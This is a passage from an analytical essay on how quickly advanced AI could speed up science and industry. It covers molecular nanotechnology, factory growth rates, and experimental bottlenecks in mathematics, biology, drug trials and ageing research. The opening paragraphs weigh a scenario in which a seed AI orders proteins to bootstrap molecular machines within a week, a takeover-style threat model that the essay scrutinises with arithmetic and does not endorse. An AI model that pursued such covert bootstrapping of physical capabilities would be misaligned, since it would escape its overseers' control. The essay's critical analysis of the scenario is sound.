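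Rough arithmetic shows why getting it right at the first attempt would be difficult. In 2023, Baker's group reported using a new program to design proteins that would stick to a chosen target, and about a fifth of them did so in the laboratory. If a first device needed twelve different proteins and each design had a one-in-five chance of working, the chance that all twelve would work would be about four in a billion. If each design had a 95% chance, it would be 54%.

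The AI could instead order twenty versions of each protein. Even at the lower success rate, it would then have an 87% chance of getting at least one good version of all twelve. But somebody would have to test the 240 proteins, which adds a round of laboratory work. Sticking to a target is also much easier for a protein than working as part of a machine. The fifth step adds more rounds, because each device has to exist before it can build the next. If the AI needed ten generations of tools and each took ten weeks to build and test, the sequence would last almost two years. The AI could finish in Yudkowsky's week only if each generation took less than a day.

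### Drexler's case and the chemists' objections

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued for molecular nanotechnology since the 1980s. He started from the ribosome, the part of a cell that joins amino acids into a protein in the order its instructions specify. The ribosome shows that programmable molecular machines are possible. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he proposed machines made of stiff, diamond-like materials that would work in a vacuum. Tiny arms would press reactive molecules against a surface at a chosen spot, so that they bonded only there.

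Such machines would be fast because they would be small. An arm 100 nanometres long is ten million times shorter than a one-metre arm, so at the same speed it can complete a movement ten million times as often. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a machine of about a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second, so it could copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion machines after ten hours, or 36 doublings.

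The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped form of carbon, replied in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) that such machines were impossible. He said a chemical reaction involves all the atoms near the bond, so a machine would need many fingers to control them, and there isn't room for that many. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom might stay stuck to the finger that had picked it up. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without them.

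Smalley then objected that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make. Living things produce wood and bone, but no steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they did not use water. Drexler answered that they would use the hard, dry chemistry of *Nanosystems*, which few chemists had tried.

The physicist Richard Jones raised a different problem in *Soft Machines* (2004). Molecules constantly jostle one another, and nanoscale surfaces stick together, so gears and bearings copied from ordinary engineering may work badly. Cells make use of the jostling, and Jones expects successful nanotechnology to look more like biology.

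Smalley's claim of impossibility went too far, because researchers had already moved single atoms to chosen places. But his question about chemistry deserved a fuller answer than it got. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such manufacturing would eventually reach, and recommended experiments to find out.

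Thinking could help more here than in most of chemistry. Stiff structures are easier to simulate than floppy ones, which was part of Drexler's reason for choosing them, and each reaction at the tip of an arm involves few enough atoms to calculate accurately. A seed AI might therefore produce much better designs than Drexler's without a laboratory. It would still need somebody to build the first arm and measure how often it made mistakes. Even one error in a million placements would leave about a thousand faults in a machine of a billion atoms.

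### What people have built so far

In 1989, Don Eigler of IBM used the tip of a scanning microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, which reportedly took 22 hours. At that rate, placing a billion atoms would take about 70,000 years, whereas Drexler imagined it taking a thousand seconds. Later researchers have automated parts of the process and placed single phosphorus atoms in silicon to make experimental electronic devices, but they still work on one small patch at a time.

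Chemists have come closer to an artificial ribosome. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in the order it finds them. It took about half a day to form each bond, while a ribosome forms up to twenty a second. Other groups have folded DNA into robotic arms that electric fields can turn within milliseconds, and Baker's laboratory has designed proteins that fit together as an axle and a rotor.

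Most of these advances use soft molecules in water, as Jones expected. Work on the diamond-like machines in *Nanosystems* has moved much more slowly. In 2023, titotal reviewed the subject and found many simulations but very few experiments. Nobody has publicly shown a molecular machine that can build a copy of itself from simple chemicals, except by using or modifying a living cell.

Living cells may be the best route to fast molecular manufacturing. A bacterium can copy itself in about twenty minutes, close to the time *Engines of Creation* gives for its imagined replicators, and companies already grow engineered microbes to make drugs and enzymes. This would help an AI that needed proteins, but it would do little for one that needed chips, since no known organism makes anything like them.

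### Robots that build factories

Ordinary machines can also make more of themselves, although far more slowly. A robot can't copy itself alone, but a large enough collection of mines, factories and robots could produce more of everything in it. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) estimates how quickly this could happen in three stages.

| Stage | Estimated growth | Main assumption |
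|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Physical output rises tenfold within a few years | AI gives every worker expert guidance and organises production better |
| Robots replace human workers | Robots and factories double about once a year | AI does all the thinking, and physical technology stays roughly as it is |
| Nanotechnology | Doubling in days or weeks | Production keeps getting faster with experience, and machines can approach the growth rates of small organisms |

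The last row is the least certain, since it depends on the technology that Drexler and the chemists argued about. The yearly doubling is easier to check. Suppose a group of factories makes new equipment worth as much as itself every year, and that all of this goes into more factories. If new factories could start work at once, growth would be continuous and the group would double in about eight months. But a half-built factory produces nothing. If building takes L years, the factories opening today come from the output of L years ago, so the growth rate g satisfies

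g = a × e<sup>−gL</sup>

where a is the share of its own value that the group produces in a year. In rich countries, buildings and equipment are worth very roughly three times a year's output, which would make a about one-third if people consumed nothing. A robot workforce could raise it, for instance by running every machine day and night.

| Time to build a factory | Doubling time if factories produce their own value in one year | Doubling time if they take three years |
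|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 25 months |
| 1 year | 15 months | 32 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 38 months |
| 4 years | 28 months | 49 months |

The calculation leaves out wear, which would slow growth, and better technology, which would speed it up. Under these assumptions, doubling once a year requires factories that take only a few months to build and repay their cost within about a year. That is optimistic for today's heavy industry but plausible for some kinds of factory. If construction takes longer, the doubling time rises much less than the building time does.

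Raw materials could become harder to extract as industry grew. Forethought's essay on the three feedback loops acknowledges this but argues that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. Energy sets a firmer limit. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries almost 9,000 times as much. If energy use grew in step with industry, 13 doublings would use up all of it. That would take 13 years if industry doubled every year, or six months if it doubled every two weeks.

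Very rapid doubling would matter more if it started from something tiny. A one-gram system that doubled every week would weigh a billion tonnes after about 50 weeks, if it could get enough material and energy.

### How long factories take now

Chip plants are among the slowest factories to build. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that plants built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. The average was 584 days in Japan and 736 in the United States.

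Recent plants are more complicated, but the gap between countries has persisted. TSMC broke ground in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months, with crews working around the clock. The Japanese plant makes less advanced chips, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Even in a finished plant, turning a blank silicon wafer into chips takes about three months, because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence.

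Data centres can be built much faster. Epoch AI has found that some of the largest can reach a gigawatt of power, about the output of a nuclear reactor, in two years or less. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up a computer with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days. It saved time by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines for power, and it bought chips that other companies had already made. There would not be enough chips and turbines to repeat this a thousand times.

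An AI with plenty of robots could copy the fastest of these projects and run more of the work in parallel, but its suppliers would soon hold it back. Every advanced chip plant needs extreme ultraviolet printing machines from the Dutch company ASML, which sold fewer than fifty of them in 2024. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts, some of which only one company knows how to make. Until robots could make those parts too, the chip industry's growth would depend on the few companies that make them.

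## Which fields of knowledge would come quickly, and which slowly?

A seed AI that was waiting for a new chip plant could go on proving theorems, because mathematics needs only computers that already exist. It could not test a heart drug in the meantime without patients, doctors and a regulator's approval. Five properties of a field largely determine how much faster thinking would speed it up:

1. latency, here the wait for a test that could settle the question
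2. noise, the random variation in results that makes researchers repeat their tests
3. serial depth, the number of tests that must follow one another
4. apparatus, such as telescopes or colliders
5. permission from ethics committees, regulators or the people who take part

Checking a result takes far longer in some fields than in others. In September 2026 an OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. *Clinical Development Success Rates* (2021), by the American industry group BIO, found that a successful drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from its first human trial to approval. That is more than five thousand times as long as the model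 took to formalise and verify its solution.

| Field | Wait for a result, with an example | Noise | Serial depth | Apparatus | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17 hours to formalise and verify Navier–Stokes (Mint) | None | High, but steps are quick | Computers | None |
| Software | Seconds for a small program, 3 months or more to train a large AI model (Chan and colleagues) | Low | High, but most steps are quick | Computers | Little |
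| Chemistry and materials | 6 minutes for a droplet experiment in PoLARIS | Low to moderate | Moderate | Robots, furnaces, X-ray machines | Safety rules |
| Molecular biology | 20 hours for a yeast culture, weeks for human cells | Moderate | High | Laboratories | Biosafety rules |
| Drug development | 10.5 years for all trials and approval (BIO) | High | Three phases of trials | Hospitals | Patients, ethics committees, regulators |
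| Ageing | 4.7 years in ASPREE, a trial of aspirin in older people | High | Several generations of treatments | Clinics | The same as for drugs |
| Ecology and climate | A season for a crop, 30 years to describe a climate | High | Moderate | Satellites, field stations | Some, for field trials |
| Particle physics | 2 years 4 months of collisions for the Higgs boson (CERN) | High | Low, but a step may need a new machine | Colliders | Government approval |
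| Astronomy | Minutes for an image, 10 years for the Rubin Observatory's main survey | Varies | Low | Telescopes | Access to sites |
| Social sciences | Days for a survey, decades for the effects of a preschool | High | Moderate | Little | Participants, governments |

The waits come from real projects, while the other entries are rough judgements. Every field also has questions that take much more or less time to answer than its typical one. The properties affect one another. Mathematicians can tolerate a high serial depth because each step may take only hours, but three rounds of experiments on human ageing could take a whole career.

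### Mathematics

Mathematics moved fastest of all these fields in 2026. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the set in between after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections explain very little of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest.

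Benchmark problems have known answers, but on 6 October OpenAI announced results on previously unsolved problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service.

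Nobody knows how many of the results are correct. About 156 of them (42%) came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean versions stated the same problems as the originals. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised 14. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

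The figures had hardly changed by late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the formalised share at about 42%. There seems to be no public count of how many results specialists have checked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious.

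The three withdrawals show how errors can spread when research moves quickly. One manuscript had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on that manuscript. A long chain of results needs a reliable check at each step, or later work may have to be thrown away. Lean can do that check within hours or days, whereas a human referee often takes months.

Quick checks also help train the AI. Chan and colleagues point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models learning from whether their own attempts succeed. A model could make thousands of attempts at a proof in the time it takes one batch of human cells to age.

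Still, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and its claims of at least some progress cover fewer than one in ten. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well, which would show whether the model solves a random tenth of open problems or only the easiest tenth. That difference strongly affects how long the rapid progress can last.

The clearest result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. Those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked on the problem for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Many mathematicians had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. Terence Tao, one of the best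 known, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Alpöge's proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could check by hand, but volunteers checked it by computer in about a day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran it through several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument. They also confirmed that the code stated the right hypothesis. Meanwhile, mathematicians were still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier.

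### What a checked proof leaves open

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid without anyone understanding it. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand every argument in his own proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding its million-dollar prize for the problem only after the proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. An AI could start building on the proof at once, but people will need much longer to learn from it.

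People also have to decide whether a computer has checked the right statement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's written solution to Navier–Stokes with the Lean version and found they did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the written one.

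A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is harder to settle. In October OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense. Five outside physicists checked the claim for about two weeks and said they were satisfied. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. Running the code again would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what the theorem means.

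In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write that description, calls the proof a "very important milestone". The AI drew on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten Balabans would have completed the proof by the 1990s. Extra copies of a good mathematician might therefore have saved decades. But Witten expects the proof to change little about how physicists work, because experiments had already given them good reason to trust the theory.

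Success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics and computer security long before it does so in general. The events of 2026 don't rule this out, since mathematics and software have the quickest and cleanest tests of any field in the table.

### An enzyme with no known function

Biology can also move quickly as long as the work consists of searching existing data. Anthropic formed a biology group in the spring of 2026 and presented the group's first result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, some 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and picked out 20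 for a closer look. Anthropic says an expert would have needed weeks or months.

One agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. Human scientists then ran all the laboratory experiments. Early results suggest researchers might be able to program the new system as they program CRISPR, but its natural function is still unknown.

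How much of the discovery the AI made on its own is also disputed. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a researcher at the University of Copenhagen says that his group had studied the system for four years without publishing, that it had shared its work with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched it. A team at Stanford had also independently described a comparable but distinct system.

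If the Copenhagen work influenced Claude, the 21 hours would understate the research behind the finding. Even if it didn't, we can't calculate a speed-up by dividing four years by 21 hours, because the 21 hours covered only the search. Finding an unusual system takes much less work than learning what it does. The agents narrowed 200,000 genes to 20 candidates, which saved a great many tests, but each candidate still needs ordinary laboratory work.

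### Trials in people

Drug development has a high serial depth because regulators normally want each phase of human trials to finish before the next begins. BIO's study gives the average length of each phase and the share of drugs that get through it:

| Stage | Main purpose | Average length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Find a safe dose | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
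| Phase 3 | Confirm the benefit in larger groups | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | The regulator examines the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the last column gives a drug entering phase 1 about an 8% chance of approval. An AI that chose better drugs could raise this considerably. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2. If those rates held and the success rates at later stages stayed the same, the chance of approval would rise to about 18%. The samples are very small, and companies may have chosen unusually safe targets. Even if the gain is real and about twice as many drugs succeed, each would still spend a decade in trials.

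AI has so far saved time in the early stages of drug development, as it did with rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Software from Insilico Medicine suggested the target and generated the molecule, and the company had a candidate after about 18 months instead of the usual several years. Human trials began around the start of 2022, and Insilico announced the phase 2 results in November 2024. The trial treated 71 patients for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those who took a placebo. Those two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, so the drug still needs a much larger trial.

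Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that its makers designed with physics simulations and machine learning, has got further. The drug company Takeda started phase 3 trials in late 2023 and announced success in December 2025. The main comparison came after 16 weeks of treatment, but the phase took about two years. Much of the remaining time was spent finding patients, treating them at different times and following them beyond the 16 weeks.

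Some of that time can be saved. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people in the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine and got a final result less than four months after it began. The companies overlapped some of the trial phases, governments paid for doses in advance, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. The disease was also spreading so fast that 170 participants soon caught it, 162 of whom had received the placebo.

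Testing a treatment's safety is harder to speed up. If a trial of n people finds no case of a side effect, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Ruling out a side effect that harms one person in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 people. A large trial can quickly test for side effects that appear soon after treatment, but not for a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

### How long would it take to test a treatment for ageing?

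Kelly's main example of a problem that thinking can't solve was ageing, and he said that no amount of thinking would reveal "how telomeres fall off". Telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, were a poor example, because theory predicted their shortening before experiments confirmed it. In 1971 the Russian biologist Alexey Olovnikov reasoned from what was known about DNA copying that chromosomes should get a little shorter each time a cell divides, and that this might explain why human cells eventually stop dividing. Researchers confirmed the shortening in ageing human cells in 1990.

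Kelly's argument is stronger for treatments. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether a drug makes people live longer, because it may act on many parts of the body at once. Suppose researchers give the drug to half of a large group, give the other half a placebo, and count deaths. They hope to detect a 20% cut in the death rate, so h, the ratio of the drug group's death rate to the placebo group's, would be 0.8.

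After d deaths, split about evenly between the groups, the random error in the logarithm of h is about 2/√d. Researchers usually want only a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To get both, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times as large as the random error. Setting ln h equal in size to 2.80 × 2/√d and solving for d gives a formula that the statistician David Schoenfeld published in 1981:

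d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> / (ln h)<sup>2</sup>

If h is 0.8, the trial needs about 630 deaths. The number of people isn't in the formula and matters only because a larger group reaches 630 deaths sooner. If 2% of the placebo group and 1.6% of the treated group die each year, as might happen among people around seventy, the average is 1.8%. In a trial of 10,000 people, there would then be 180 deaths a year, and the trial would take 3.5 years. With 100,000 people, it would take about four months.

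Detecting a smaller effect requires far more deaths. A trial needs about 2,800 to detect a 10% cut and nearly 12,000 to detect a 5% cut, which is more than the number of participants in the smaller trial. Volunteers also tend to be healthier than other people their age, so fewer of them die. ASPREE, the aspirin trial in the table, followed 19,114 older people in Australia and the United States, and only about 1.2% died each year. At that rate, it would take more than five years for 630 people in a group of 10,000 to die. Recruitment would add to that time. It took over four years for ASPREE, although an AI with plenty of helpers might do it much faster.

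This assumes that the drug starts to save lives at once. If the benefit appears only after ten years, enrolling more people cannot shorten that wait. Of 100,000 people who joined at seventy, perhaps 73,000 would still be alive at eighty, when death rates are more than twice as high as at seventy. The 630 informative deaths would then come within about three months, but the whole trial would take more than ten years. With a million people, it would still take about ten years and one week.

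Researchers can get quicker answers from animals with short lives. A laboratory worm lives about three weeks and a mouse two to three years. In 2009 American researchers reported that rapamycin, a drug given to transplant patients, lengthened the lives of mice even when treatment began late in life. No trial has yet shown whether it does the same for people. An AI could run many rounds of worm experiments in a year and might find treatments that no human team would think of. It would still have to find out which of them work in people.

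Getting permission and money can add to the wait. Around 2015, American researchers proposed a six-year trial of the diabetes drug metformin in 3,000 older people, to see whether it delays the diseases of old age. Ten years later, they were still looking for most of the funding. Metformin is cheap and out of patent, so no company stands to make much from a good result.

### Early markers

The main way to avoid a long wait is to find an early marker, something researchers can measure soon after treatment that reliably predicts what will happen later. One example is the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. In the 1990s researchers found that when a drug lowered this amount, patients lived longer. Regulators could then approve new HIV drugs based on blood tests taken months into treatment, instead of waiting for enough patients to fall ill or die.

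A marker of human ageing would need one full-length round to confirm it, like the chemical change that might shorten the drug team's tests. If the marker responded within a year, a project of three ten-year rounds could take twelve years instead of thirty.

But a marker can predict death very well and still be useless for testing drugs. Grey hair predicts death because older people have more of it, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. A marker works only if a drug's effect on the marker reflects the drug's full effect on the outcome, including any harm the drug does in other ways.

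Doctors have made this mistake with fatal results. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats. An American trial then tested whether two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, saved lives. The drugs suppressed the beats as intended, but after ten months 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

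Torcetrapib failed in a similar way. It raised "good" cholesterol by about 72% and lowered the "bad" kind by 25%, changes that normally go with healthier hearts. Pfizer stopped its trial of about 15,000 people in December 2006, after 82 patients had died on the drug and 51 without it. The company Recursion had a milder failure with REC-994, an existing compound that its AI had selected for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Brain scans looked promising after a year, but the improvement did not hold up with longer treatment, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

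For ageing, the leading candidates are "epigenetic clocks", which estimate age or the risk of death from chemical marks on DNA. Researchers tried several on blood from a trial in which people ate about 12% less for two years. One clock showed ageing slowing by 2% to 3%, while two others showed no clear change. Nobody knows which clock was right, because the trial was far too small and short to measure effects on lifespan.

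A much better thinker could help a lot here, because several large trials have stored blood from thousands of participants, and researchers know which of them later died. An AI could invent a new marker and test it on that blood without waiting for anyone to age. However, it could check the marker only against treatments that people have already tried, and very few of those are known to change how long healthy people live. The marker might be misleading for a new treatment that works in an unfamiliar way, as happened with torcetrapib. Researchers would probably accept the marker only after it had correctly predicted the effects of several quite different treatments, and they would have to wait for the first few of those results.

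### What stays slow on every view

Some knowledge would come slowly even if Yudkowsky is right about how much a superintelligence could learn from a little data, because it depends on events that have not happened yet. In 1985 American seismologists expected a moderate earthquake at Parkfield, California, by 1993 and filled the area with instruments. The earthquake came in 2004, and improving the instruments in the meantime could not have made it come sooner.

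Astronomers face the same problem with supernovae. In 1987, detectors caught about two dozen neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, from a star that had exploded in a neighbouring galaxy. Today's detectors would catch thousands from an explosion in our own galaxy, which would reveal far more about how a star collapses, but our galaxy probably has only one or two such explosions a century.

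Long lives cause a different kind of delay, although scientists can sometimes avoid it by comparing individuals of different ages. A star like the Sun takes about ten billion years to grow old, but astronomers know the stages well because they can see millions of such stars at different ages. The method works less well for people. Today's eighty-year-olds grew up with different food, diseases and medicines from today's thirty-year-olds, so age doesn't explain all the differences between them. To learn how a treatment given in childhood affects people at eighty, researchers have to wait for the treated children to reach that age.

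Events that happen only once are hard to study because researchers can't rerun them. For example, scientists have only one Earth on which to observe the effect of carbon dioxide. In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling the amount in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The UN's climate panel gave the same range in 2013, although computers were more than a million times as fast by then. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 degrees, partly because scientists had combined better evidence from past climates with longer records of recent warming.

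A seed AI could still learn new things about the past. In 2023, a contest called the Vesuvius Challenge led to the recovery of the first long passages from a scroll that the eruption of Vesuvius had charred in AD 79. The winners used machine learning to find traces of ink in X-ray scans of the rolled-up scroll. An AI that read every surviving document could teach historians a lot very quickly, but it could not read documents that had burned completely.

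Research on people is limited by what they will agree to, but some social science could still speed up dramatically. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Researchers could use such predictions to skip many surveys. But the experiments mostly measured immediate reactions to something people had read. Longer-term effects can take years to study. The charity GiveDirectly is paying some Kenyan villagers a basic income for twelve years, partly to learn whether people plan differently when they can count on the money for so long, and a one-year trial couldn't show the full effect.

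Researchers can also shorten a wait by running a human challenge trial, in which they infect consenting volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. British researchers announced such a trial for Covid-19 in October 2020 and infected the first of 36 volunteers in March 2021. They spent most of the five months in between preparing a safe dose and getting approval. Once volunteers were infected, the virus was detectable in their throats after about two days.

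## How much faster would knowledge grow overall?

If mathematics advances much faster while trials of ageing treatments still take ten years, any single figure for the growth of knowledge depends on how one combines the fields. Suppose one field in ten went 91 times as fast and the other nine didn't speed up. The average speed-up would be tenfold, but a project that previously needed equal time in all ten fields would finish only 1.11 times as fast.

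Published estimates of the overall speed-up range from very little to about a thousandfold. The writers differ partly because they measure different things, but mostly because they make different assumptions about experiments.

The highest figure is the thousand years of science in one year that Loosemore and Goertzel suggested, on the condition that experiments don't limit the pace. They imagined an AI a thousand times as capable as a person and assumed science would speed up in proportion, without calculating the figure from a model of research. For it to hold, the unavoidable waiting in a thousand years of research would have to fit into one year, and in medicine a single ordinary drug trial would take longer than that. They also say they have no solid basis for guessing where the limits on experiments lie, so the figure is better read as what would happen without such limits than as a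 forecast.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most detailed calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress, or far more, within ten years, starting soon after it contributes as much thinking to research as all human researchers do. Their calculation measures progress by productivity, meaning how much an economy can produce with given workers and equipment, so it doesn't count a theorem that nobody uses.

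They assume that technology, A, improves at a rate that depends on research effort, S:

growth rate of A = α × S<sup>0.75</sup> × A<sup>−2.4</sup>

Here α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 is λ from the earlier sections, and the exponent −2.4 makes improvements harder to find as technology advances. In recent decades research effort has grown by about 4% a year, which in this formula gives productivity growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. The effort needed for a century of progress in a decade then follows in three steps:

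1. To make progress ten times as fast, effort must rise by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5.
2. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must also grow as much in the decade as it normally would in a century. At 4% a year, that is about fiftyfold.
3. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 1,100-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse get about 620 because they treat ten years of 4% growth as 40%, when it compounds to 48%. The error doesn't affect the rest of their argument, where they use 1,000.

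They expect AI to supply far more than that. Their conservative scenario assumes that the computing power for training stops growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Even then, software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power for running AI doubles, so research effort would grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By their formula, that increase would bring roughly three centuries of progress. Later in the paper they put the low end at ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match their own table, so the smaller figure is safer to use.

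So far the calculation treats research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, they raise the required increase tenfold, from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. A ten-million-fold increase is still a thousand times larger than that, and they conclude that a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely.

### Can more thinking pay for missing experiments?

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the tenfold allowance with a model in a footnote. Wages make up about 70% of spending on research, so they write research effort as C<sup>0.7</sup>P<sup>0.3</sup>, where C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment. If P never grows, thinking has to increase by a factor of 1,100<sup>1/0.7</sup>, or about 22,000, to raise research effort 1,100-fold. That is twice their allowance, but a ten-million-fold increase in the AI workforce would still be hundreds of times more than needed.

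But this formula assumes that enough thinking can always replace experiments. It is the formula for trading thought for tests with ρ set to 0, where research has no maximum pace. It implies that a world that lost 99.9% of its laboratories could keep up today's pace of research by doing about 19 times as much thinking, which is hard to believe for medicine or materials science.

If thinking and experiments are complements, no amount of thinking is enough without more experiments. The next table shows how much experimental work would have to grow over the decade to reach the 1,100-fold increase in research effort, assuming unlimited thinking and the same 70% and 30% weights.

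| ρ | Growth in experiments needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| −0.2 | About 3-fold |
| −0.25 | About 9-fold |
| −0.5 | About 100-fold |
| −1 | About 330-fold |

Economists' estimates of ρ cover nearly the whole table. The growth required in the bottom row is demanding but not absurd, because it doesn't all have to come from new buildings. Ten times as many laboratories, each running tests eleven times as fast and learning three times as much from each test, would be enough. The first years would be the hardest, since the calculation requires a tenfold pace from the start and laboratories take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress could take a few years to speed up.

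They also test a version suggested by Trammell, in which AI does the easily divided work first and the remaining work increasingly has to wait for tests done in sequence. The pace of progress then grows only with the logarithm of research effort, so a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast as today. They admit that the case "no longer seems clear" on this version. The case is weaker than they suggest, because research would reach that pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grew fivefold every year, the average pace would be about seven times today's, and the decade would bring about 70 years of progress at today's pace. This version also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

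Their other arguments don't depend on a formula. They point out that the slowest fields don't limit the average, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a lack of progress in drug development. That is true of an average, but they also note that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive. If AI made theorems very easy to produce, a million more of them might hardly raise productivity.

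A better argument is that scarce experiments would become much better. With so much thinking available, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful tests and studying the results. People could also move into laboratory work under AI direction until robots took over. This is a good reason to expect experimental work to grow, which every row of the table except the first requires. A century of progress in a decade is plausible if laboratories improve and multiply along with the AI, but the calculation doesn't show that thinking alone could achieve it.

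### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei gives a lower estimate for a narrower field. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that would limit it:

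1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
2. Data may be missing. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better than today's without more results from accelerators.
3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead.
4. People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
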